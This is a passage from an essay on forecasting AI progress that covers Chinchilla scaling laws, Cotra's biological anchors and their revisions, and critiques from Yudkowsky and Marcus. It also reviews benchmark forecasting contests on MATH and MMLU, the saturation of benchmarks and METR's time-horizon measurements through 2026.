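These losses are only an illustration, because the real models were trained on a different mix of text. The total losses are close, but only the part above E can shrink, and Chinchilla's is 14% smaller than Gopher's. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's weights, yet it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, which is more than 7 points above Gopher.

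With equal exponents, reaching a given loss takes the least compute when the two penalties are equal, which happens at D/N = (1,488 ÷ 521)^(1/0.3527), or about 20 tokens per weight. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per weight. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio stays nearly constant as compute budgets grow only because the two fitted exponents are nearly equal. The ratio also leaves out the compute used to run a model after training. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, companies often train a smaller model on far more text than this ratio suggests because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

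The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Halving both penalties takes 7.1 times as many weights and 7.1 times as many tokens, and therefore about 51 times the compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to Hoffmann's runs that used less compute, then used it to predict the runs that used more. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened, although the formula matches all the runs well when it is fitted to all of them.

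### Why loss does not predict abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. A model can lower its loss by learning grammar, facts about football or how to add, and the formula does not distinguish between them. Kaplan's team found that models with a lower loss on text like their training data also did better on other kinds of text, such as books. This shows that the improvement is general, but not what a model will be able to do.

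GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic improved abruptly with size. According to OpenAI's paper, a version with 13 billion weights got two-digit additions and subtractions right about half the time. The full model got nearly all of them right and also solved most three-digit problems, on which the smaller one had scored under 10%. By Kaplan's formula, loss falls smoothly as size grows, and the same increase lowers it by 18%.

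Part of the suddenness comes from how people score such tasks. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of problems, and one that gets each right 95% of the time will solve 60%. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that most reported jumps in ability disappear when the scoring gives partial credit. This explains past jumps well but is less help in predicting future ones, because a forecaster rarely knows how many steps a task involves or how reliable the next model will be at each.

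In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had used scaling laws to predict the model's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It had also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, GPT-4 did much better on one task, whereas earlier models had done steadily worse as they got larger.

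### Cotra's anchors

The loss curve alone is therefore not enough to forecast a date for human-level AI. Cotra based her forecast on the brain, as Moravec had, but she also accounted for the compute needed for training. Her report defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much compute a company would need to train such a model with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. In her post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

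Ajeya Cotra started from an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the middle of a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. She then assumed that an equally capable AI would need ten times as many, after comparing human designs with evolved ones and existing AI with animals of similar computing power.

The amount of computation needed to train such a network depends on what Cotra called its horizon, how long it must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts words gets feedback within about a second, while someone learning to run a company might wait years. In Scott Alexander's simplified account, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, training takes about 10³⁰ operations per second of horizon. Cotra considered three ranges of horizon and added three quite different comparisons with biology. The medians below come from Epoch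 AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, and the weights, her probabilities for each anchor, come from Astral Codex Ten.

| Anchor | Assumption | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's computing power, as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
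| Medium horizon | Feedback in 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback in 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were too low.

The evolution figure is the product of 10¹⁶ seconds, 10²⁰ animals alive at a time, and 10⁵ operations per second for each animal, the rate assumed for a nematode worm. The lifetime figure began as 10¹⁵ operations per second times a billion seconds of growing up, or 10²⁴, about three times the computation used to train GPT-3. Cotra raised it substantially because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's and because such a low figure implied that transformative AI should almost have existed already.

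A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. For algorithmic efficiency, she relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years because researchers can work directly on a benchmark like ImageNet but not on transformative AI, which does not exist yet.

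The result was a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052.

### Changing one input

A simplified version of the calculation shows which inputs matter. It uses the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ operations, near the middle of Cotra's weighted range, and assumes that the efficiency of methods doubles every 2.5 years. In 2025, $1 billion buys 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ × 4 = 4 × 10²⁶ operations. With methods four times as efficient as in 2020, these are equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations using 2020 methods. The requirement is about 19 million times larger, or 24.2 doublings. Each year adds 0.5 doublings from spending, 0.4 from cheaper computing and 0.4 from better methods, so the gap closes in 24.2 ÷ 1.3 = 18.6 years, around 2044.

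| Single change | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Computing prices halve every 3.5 years | 2046 |
| Requirement ten times lower | 2041 |
| Efficiency doubles every 16 months, the AlexNet rate | 2039 |
| Efficiency triples every year | 2032 |

Cotra's full model gave a later date, partly because it allowed for requirements above all six anchors and limited how far each trend could run. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than three years, while an error in a growth rate compounds every year. Readers argued most about nematodes and genomes, but Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research" on the input that mattered most.

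### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. She did so mainly because she had lowered her threshold for it. She now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it would soon produce whatever else was needed. AI research gives quick feedback, so short horizons became more plausible. She had also found that computing in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed.

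The Chinchilla result pushed her forecast the other way. The 2020 report had assumed, largely from Kaplan's work, that the data a model needs grows in proportion to N^0.8, where N is its number of parameters, according to a reply in the discussion of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Hoffmann's correction made the data proportional to N, so a network a thousand times larger would need 1,000 times the data instead of about 250 times.

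Oddly, a more efficient way to train models delays the forecast, because Cotra fixed the network's size by comparison with the brain. Had she fixed a target loss instead, the same discovery would have brought the date forward. Another commenter thought the comparison itself was flawed. An animal can double its training data only by living longer or taking in information faster, so evolution may have made brains larger than an engineer with unlimited text would choose. An AI could then match people with a much smaller network. This seems right, and it weakens the anchors more than any dispute about operations per second.

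In the same year, Marius Hobbhahn put his own inputs into Cotra's model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He assumed that efficiency doubled every 1.3 to 1.6 years and that AI would need less compute than the brain rather than more, and he gave the evolution and genome anchors very little weight. The median forecast moved to 2036, or 2032 with more aggressive inputs. By December 2023, he thought even the aggressive version was too slow.

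### Objections from both sides

Yudkowsky rejected the method in a 2021 essay. He argued that the first general AI would use computing power differently from the brain, so the brain's total computing power was no more informative than its electricity consumption. He also objected to the assumption of steady efficiency gains. If methods double in efficiency every two or three years, a program using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, which nobody who knew the Go programs of 2006 would believe. This is a strong objection to treating inventions as a steady reduction in the compute required, and it is supported by Gundlach and colleagues' finding that a few inventions account for most of the gains.

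He expected AI sooner than Cotra did. If deep learning would take until the 2050s, he reasoned, researchers would find something better before then.

Others thought Cotra's dates were too early or her confidence unjustified. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model essentially assumed Moore's law would continue, since almost any computing requirement becomes affordable if computing gets cheaper for enough decades. A commenter on Cotra's update pointed out that governments have tightly restricted nuclear power and human cloning, and could restrict AI by controlling a few chip factories. Epoch AI's comparison listed a median of 2060 for Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy.

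In 2022 Alexander tried his own inputs and got 2065. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, but slower growth in computing power and a spending limit a tenth as high. He also worried that compute might be the wrong thing to measure. He joked that a Victorian who noticed that the moon travels through space might have extrapolated the size of ships to find out when one would be as large as the moon. The agreement among methods bothered him too. Four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, as did most other forecasters, even though the anchors differed by many orders of magnitude.

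### The retrospectives of 2025 and 2026

Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He concluded that Cotra had been right about the structure of the problem and the growth of spending but wrong about algorithmic progress, which had run at about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed. This faster progress, together with longer training runs, which she had left out, made effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

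Cotra's assumptions about spending and chips imply that the largest training run in September 2026 would use about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly a quarter more than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's 2018 trend gave estimates that were far too high.

Cotra's error on efficiency began with her choice of benchmark. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and Alexander notes that measured progress is much slower on easy tasks than at the frontier. Cotra then lowered the rate further, arguing that researchers improve fastest on whatever they can measure. The argument was sensible, but the adjustment made her estimate less accurate. She was open about how little she knew, however, and nostalgebraist had noted in passing that this input rested on one paper about image classifiers.

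Alexander's summary is that misjudging one parameter can ruin a whole project, but the calculation he cites in support changes more than one. In *Takeoff speeds update* (February 2025), John Crox put newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a successor to Cotra's. Davidson's model had forecast that AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. Faster growth in compute and efficiency moved the date only to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations, a figure he reached by estimating that the AI of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research and working upward from there.

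So the correction replaced the biological anchor as well as fixing a growth rate. The 2.5% figure was also a guess, from a range of 1% to 10%. Other successors have kept Cotra's framework but used other substitutes for the brain anchor. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines a compute requirement with projected algorithmic progress, investment and computing costs, much as Cotra did. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that bases its requirement on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete.

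It is too early to judge Cotra's median forecast of 2052. Alexander calls it implausible because most current forecasts are earlier, but this only compares it with other forecasts. Only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, has had anything like a test. If efficiency tripled every year after 2020, Astra's training was equivalent to roughly 10³⁰ operations at 2020 efficiency, well above the anchor's 10²⁸. AI had not had the effect of an industrial revolution by December 2026, so the anchor was probably too low, although a technology's economic effects can take years to appear.

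### From GPT-4 to 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used the same arithmetic without the comparison to the brain in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He measured progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency each improved by about half an order of magnitude a year. He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", meaning changes that let people get more from a model, such as training it to follow instructions, reason step by step or use tools.

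He described four years of this progress as taking models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Another four years at a similar pace would bring another jump that size, so he thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

Aschenbrenner's compute forecast is on track. He predicted growth of half an order of magnitude a year, which would be 56 times over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra, and Astra took about 47 times as much compute. He was also right to expect large gains from unhobbling, since models that reason at length and work as agents account for much of what changed after 2024. A forecaster using only Hoffmann's formula would have missed those gains, because the formula covers only how well a model predicts text.

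The comparison to school ages is the weak part of the forecast. It puts an uneven set of abilities on one scale, and the scaling laws don't imply that equal multiples of compute produce equal steps on that scale. GPT-4 could answer more legal questions than any high-school student, but it also made mistakes that few of them would make. Starting from a current model avoids Cotra's problems with brain estimates and horizon lengths, and it gives a forecast that people can check by the end of 2027.

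### Marcus and the wall

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the best-known forecasts that deep learning would reach a limit. His paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, from January 2018, asked whether deep learning was approaching a wall and listed ten weaknesses. In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in *Nautilus* in March 2022, he argued that scaling laws were observations, not laws of nature, and might stop holding, just as Moore's law had slowed. He also argued that predicting words well was not the same as understanding them.

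The Chinchilla paper appeared less than three weeks later, and GPT-4 followed within a year. Both versions of the wall prediction were wrong about overall progress, but his specific points were more accurate.

| Marcus's point in 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep learning needs far more data than people do | Still true. Chinchilla trained on thousands of times more words than a person meets growing up |
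| What it learns transfers poorly to new problems | Mostly wrong, since one pretrained model now does thousands of different tasks |
| It struggles with open-ended reasoning | Wrong for mathematics, where AI now solves research problems |
| People cannot fully trust its answers | Still true. Leading models invent facts and make mistakes on easy pictures |
| It needs other techniques to reach general intelligence | Partly right, since models now rely on code, search and proof checkers |

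Marcus was also right that a falling loss does not measure understanding. He took this as a reason to doubt that understanding would improve, but it supports only uncertainty about how much it would. In December 2022 he made narrower predictions about GPT-4, including that it would still make silly mistakes and confidently state falsehoods, and these came true within months. He was more accurate when he predicted specific faults in a specific model than when he inferred from a list of faults that progress was about to stop.

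## Extrapolating benchmark scores since 2021

Marcus's predictions about GPT-4 were useful because people could check them within months. Other forecasters have predicted specific benchmark scores. Falling error rates on ImageNet had made it normal to judge AI by its trend on a benchmark and to extend that trend to predict future progress. Since 2021, several groups have recorded such predictions with probabilities and compared them with the results.

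### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters had to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions that Steinhardt's group had recently released. A Berkeley doctoral student solved about 75% of the problems and a gold medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad about 90%, while the best AI system solved 6.9%. Another was MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which Chinchilla later beat Gopher, and the best score on it at the time was 44%.

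The forecasters expected the MATH record to reach 12.7% in 2022 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found this predicted progress surprisingly fast, and was not sure that the top of his range would have included 50%. On the day the 2022 forecast came due, Google presented Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which solved 50.3% of the problems. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions.

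The table also gives the median forecasts that users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, made in July 2022.

| Benchmark, June 30 | Hypermind, 2021 | Metaculus, 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 12.7% | | 50.3% |
| MATH, 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| MATH, 2024 | 31% | 83% | about 90% |
| MATH, 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8% |
| MMLU, 2022 | 57.1% | | 67.5% |
| MMLU, 2023 | | 83% | 86.4% |
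| MMLU, 2024 | | 88% | about 90% |
| MMLU, 2025 | | 93% | at least 92% |

The MATH figure for 2024 comes from Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024). The 2025 figure is the result of Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which closed in January 2025. On MMLU, Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90% in December 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 92% in September 2024.

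If the first deadline had come a day earlier, the MATH record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But the later rows show that they missed one jump and also badly underestimated the trend.

One possible excuse is that Hypermind limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, confirmed this in a comment but thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of MATH scores above 50.3% in 2026, four years later.

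A better explanation, from another commenter, is that researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH by 2021, so there was hardly a trend to extend, and first attempts at a benchmark are often poor. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. That precedent would have justified a much wider forecast range for MATH.

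### Allowing for a slowdown

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 in a one-hour exercise with his research group. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), he calculated that the MATH record had risen by about 2.9 percentage points a month. Extending that rate for a year gives 50.3 + 12 × 2.9 = 85.1%. Other benchmarks had slowed after their first large gains, so he guessed that progress would be 60% as fast, which gives 71%. The actual result was 69.6%.

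For MMLU he started from 74.2%, his estimate for a new model that combined the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva, instead of the record of 67.5%. Minerva had done much better than Chinchilla on the science and mathematics questions. The record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and three quarters of that rate would add 10.8 points to his starting figure, for a score of 85%. After considering other estimates he settled on about 83%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Hypermind's median forecast that July was 72.5%, which was lower than his estimate for combining the two existing models.

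In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that the Metaculus crowd had done about as well as he had, and that Hypermind's forecasters had done worst. He had identified most of the sources of improvement in advance, but had forgotten that larger models are usually also trained on more data.

Two good forecasts are a small sample, and the slowdown factors were guesses. The MATH result also depended on the rules. A version of OpenAI's record-setting system scored about 10 points higher, but it did not count because it was trained on data that the rules excluded. In August 2023, other researchers reported a score of 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could run code. The rules barred calculators because a simple script can solve some competition problems by trying every possible answer.

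### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted threats to humanity. They worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much.

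Several questions concerned the arrival of advanced AI. In one, this meant a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile judge, answer expert questions in many fields, solve job-interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median date as 2060 and the experts' as 2046. Only nine of those experts specialized in AI, but their median was also 2046.

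Another question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that can cheaply replace all human labor or change the economy as much as that would. The definitions differ, but it is hard to believe that AGI is less likely to exist by 2070 than Bostrom is to affirm its existence by 2050.

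The tournament also asked about inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model, such as the growth of computing. Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into the model and kept Cotra's estimate of the compute required. This gave a chance of about 3% that somebody could afford the necessary training by 2030 and 20% by 2050, less than half of Cotra's 2020 figures, and a median date of about 2080. Since the compute requirement was the same, the later date must come from slower projected growth in the amount of training a company could afford. Effective compute has grown faster than Cotra assumed, so this forecast is further off than hers. However, the superforecasters had never endorsed the model, and 2080 was not their answer to any question.

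By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
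| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favor the AI experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on better language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate every kind of technical progress.

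The typical member of each group failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not clearly beat the algorithm. Accuracy on the short-term questions also did not correlate significantly with people's views of long-term risks, so the scores help little in deciding whose predictions for 2100 to trust.

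Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most notable public predictions about 2025 were too high. People who publish striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI, whereas tournaments also include people who would not otherwise have made a public prediction.

### Why the ceiling hides progress

Most benchmark scores cannot go above 100%, so their curves must eventually flatten however fast AI improves. This is called saturation. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly triple every year:

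| Year | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 6 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 |

Extending the gain from year 2 to year 3 in a straight line gives a predicted score of 125% for year 5. Someone who saw only the last two rows might think that progress had almost stopped, although the odds tripled as before. Errors in the answer key distort the trend further, because if 3% of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model should score about 97%.

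The record score on MATH rose by about 20 points between June 2023 and June 2024, but by only 5 points in the next six months. Progress did not slow when measured by halvings of the error rate. The error rate fell from about 30% to 10% in the first period, or 1.6 halvings in a year, and from 10% to 5.2% in the second, or 0.9 halvings in six months.

The choice of benchmark affects a forecast as much as the choice of scale. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, MATH scores reached a level that forecasters had expected to take three years longer. Scores on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests image classifiers on pictures altered to fool them, rose slightly more slowly than forecast. Someone who followed only one of these benchmarks would have misjudged progress on the other.

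Extrapolation works best over short periods, on tests where scores are neither close to zero nor close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that collected forecasts for five benchmarks. The forecasts for RE-Bench (AI research tasks) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) were almost exactly right. Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software.

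Longer forecasts need tests that do not exist yet. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can predict the scores of 2035's models, because no current benchmark is hard enough to challenge them.

### Measuring AI in hours

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to avoid the ceiling by measuring tasks in human working time. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, calculated it in four steps:

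1. Have people with relevant expertise do each task, and record how long they take.
2. Have the AI model attempt the same tasks, and record how often it succeeds.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the time horizon and b a number that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is one hour and b is 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Anyone who needs 80% reliability should therefore treat it as a 15-minute model.

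AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's coauthors, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person that long, not that the model itself works for that long. Most of the tasks involve software.

Bloom and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since GPT-2 in 2019, reaching about an hour in March 2025. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. If the trend continued and applied to real software work, they expected AI to be able to do many software tasks that take people a month within five years.

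### Two rates from March 2025

In November 2026, METR reported that models were quickly improving at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills had become harder to measure. It estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. A forecaster starting from a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have had to predict 20 months of growth. The third column extrapolates at each rate to a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

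| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | mid-2029 |
| 4.2 months (fits the 27 hours) | 27 hours | late 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours | mid-2027 |

The seven-month rate gives about a quarter of the measured horizon, and the 3.6-month rate gives 1.7 times the measured horizon. The faster rate was closer, but nobody could have been sure of that in March 2025, when forecasters had to choose between the trend in six years of data and a possible recent change in it. The choice moves the forecast date for month-long tasks by two years.

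The measured horizons are not fully comparable either, because METR changed its tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an update in early 2026 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The horizon doubled every 3.5 months from March 2025 to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and every 4.8 months from then until November 2026. The change in tasks could account for this apparent slowdown.

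*METR Time Horizons* put the new rate of growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning and that share could not keep rising for long. METR's November report did not find a slower rate. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of the horizon for the whole of 2026 that looked clearly too low by early March.

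METR's scale has no fixed maximum, but in practice it stops at the longest tasks that METR can build and time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%. Longer tasks are expensive because timing three people on one 27-hour task takes two working weeks of skilled labor. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

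The time a task takes people may also be becoming a less useful measure of its difficulty. The November report found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. The new tasks behind the 27-hour figure have answers that METR can check. Much real work does not, though models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such curves because no measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, where one more degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. Going from 5% to 10% on a benchmark might matter more or less than going from 50% to 90%. In Lewis's view, a higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. The objection also applies to hours, since going from four-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks may be a larger or smaller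 step than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks.

This rules out claims that AI in general is improving "exponentially", but people can still extend METR's line to estimate when AI will complete week-long programming tasks, without assuming that every doubling is an equal improvement in ability. Applying that estimate to other work is a bigger inference. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that many people who share the chart imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although the chart measures software tasks.

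### Why people expect the line to continue

Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, argues that benchmarking produces a conservative view of the future, in which researchers expect present patterns to continue. He says the practice took hold partly because speech recognition had a poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs accused researchers in the field of "glamor" and "deceit", and tests with a clear score later gave funders evidence of progress. Researchers resented the tests at first, then began to run them on themselves as often as they could. When a benchmark saturates, they design a harder one and the sequence of small gains resumes.

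Campolo's argument about why people extrapolate fits the forecasters of 2021, who gave too much weight to a score of 6.9%. But an expectation that comes from habit can still be accurate. In the 2022 tournament, extending the trend beat the typical forecaster, and Steinhardt's discounted trend came within 2 points of the actual score on MATH.

Researchers' incentives may also make the curves smoother than the underlying progress. Greenblatt, in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, gives the example of batch normalization, a 2015 method that keeps the numbers passed between a network's layers within a steady range. It was a large advance that later networks relied on, yet the researchers who introduced it lowered the best ImageNet top-5 error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt suspects that they stopped improving their system once they had the record. If so, a large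 invention can produce only a small change in a benchmark curve, and progress might be more abrupt where people have other incentives.

A commenter replied that the same incentives will probably apply to advanced AI, since many people will be competing for small improvements up to the end. Minerva is a different kind of counterexample, because Google did not stop at 8% on MATH. The argument is also weaker for time horizons, because METR tests the models itself. A company therefore cannot stop as soon as it has a record on METR's tasks, although it can still choose when to release a model.

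### Gaps in the forecasting record

In April 2026 the research organization RAND reviewed the field in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which four researchers directed, checked and revised. The review found that too few predictions had resolved to show which forecasters' probabilities to trust, and that no one had independently validated the most influential models of AI progress. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and some scores are too high because the test questions were in the training data, a problem called contamination.

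Forecasters of general AI lack resolved predictions to learn from, but benchmark forecasters now have several years of results. Outsiders have also begun to check influential forecasting models, as Alexander did with Cotra's, though a blogger's retrospective falls short of the systematic testing described in the review.

To prevent contamination, the review recommends secret test questions and benchmarks that change every month. These would make scores more trustworthy but harder to extrapolate. If the questions change, a higher score may only mean that the new ones are easier, and outsiders cannot check the difficulty of secret questions.

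The review also advises governments to prepare for several possible futures and to agree in advance on what would make them change their plans. One of its examples is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If that means at least 80 hours of work, METR's measured horizon would reach it in about May 2027 by doubling every 3.6 months, or in about October 2027 by doubling every seven months. Those dates are for a 50% success rate on self-contained tasks, so reliable work on real projects would probably come later.
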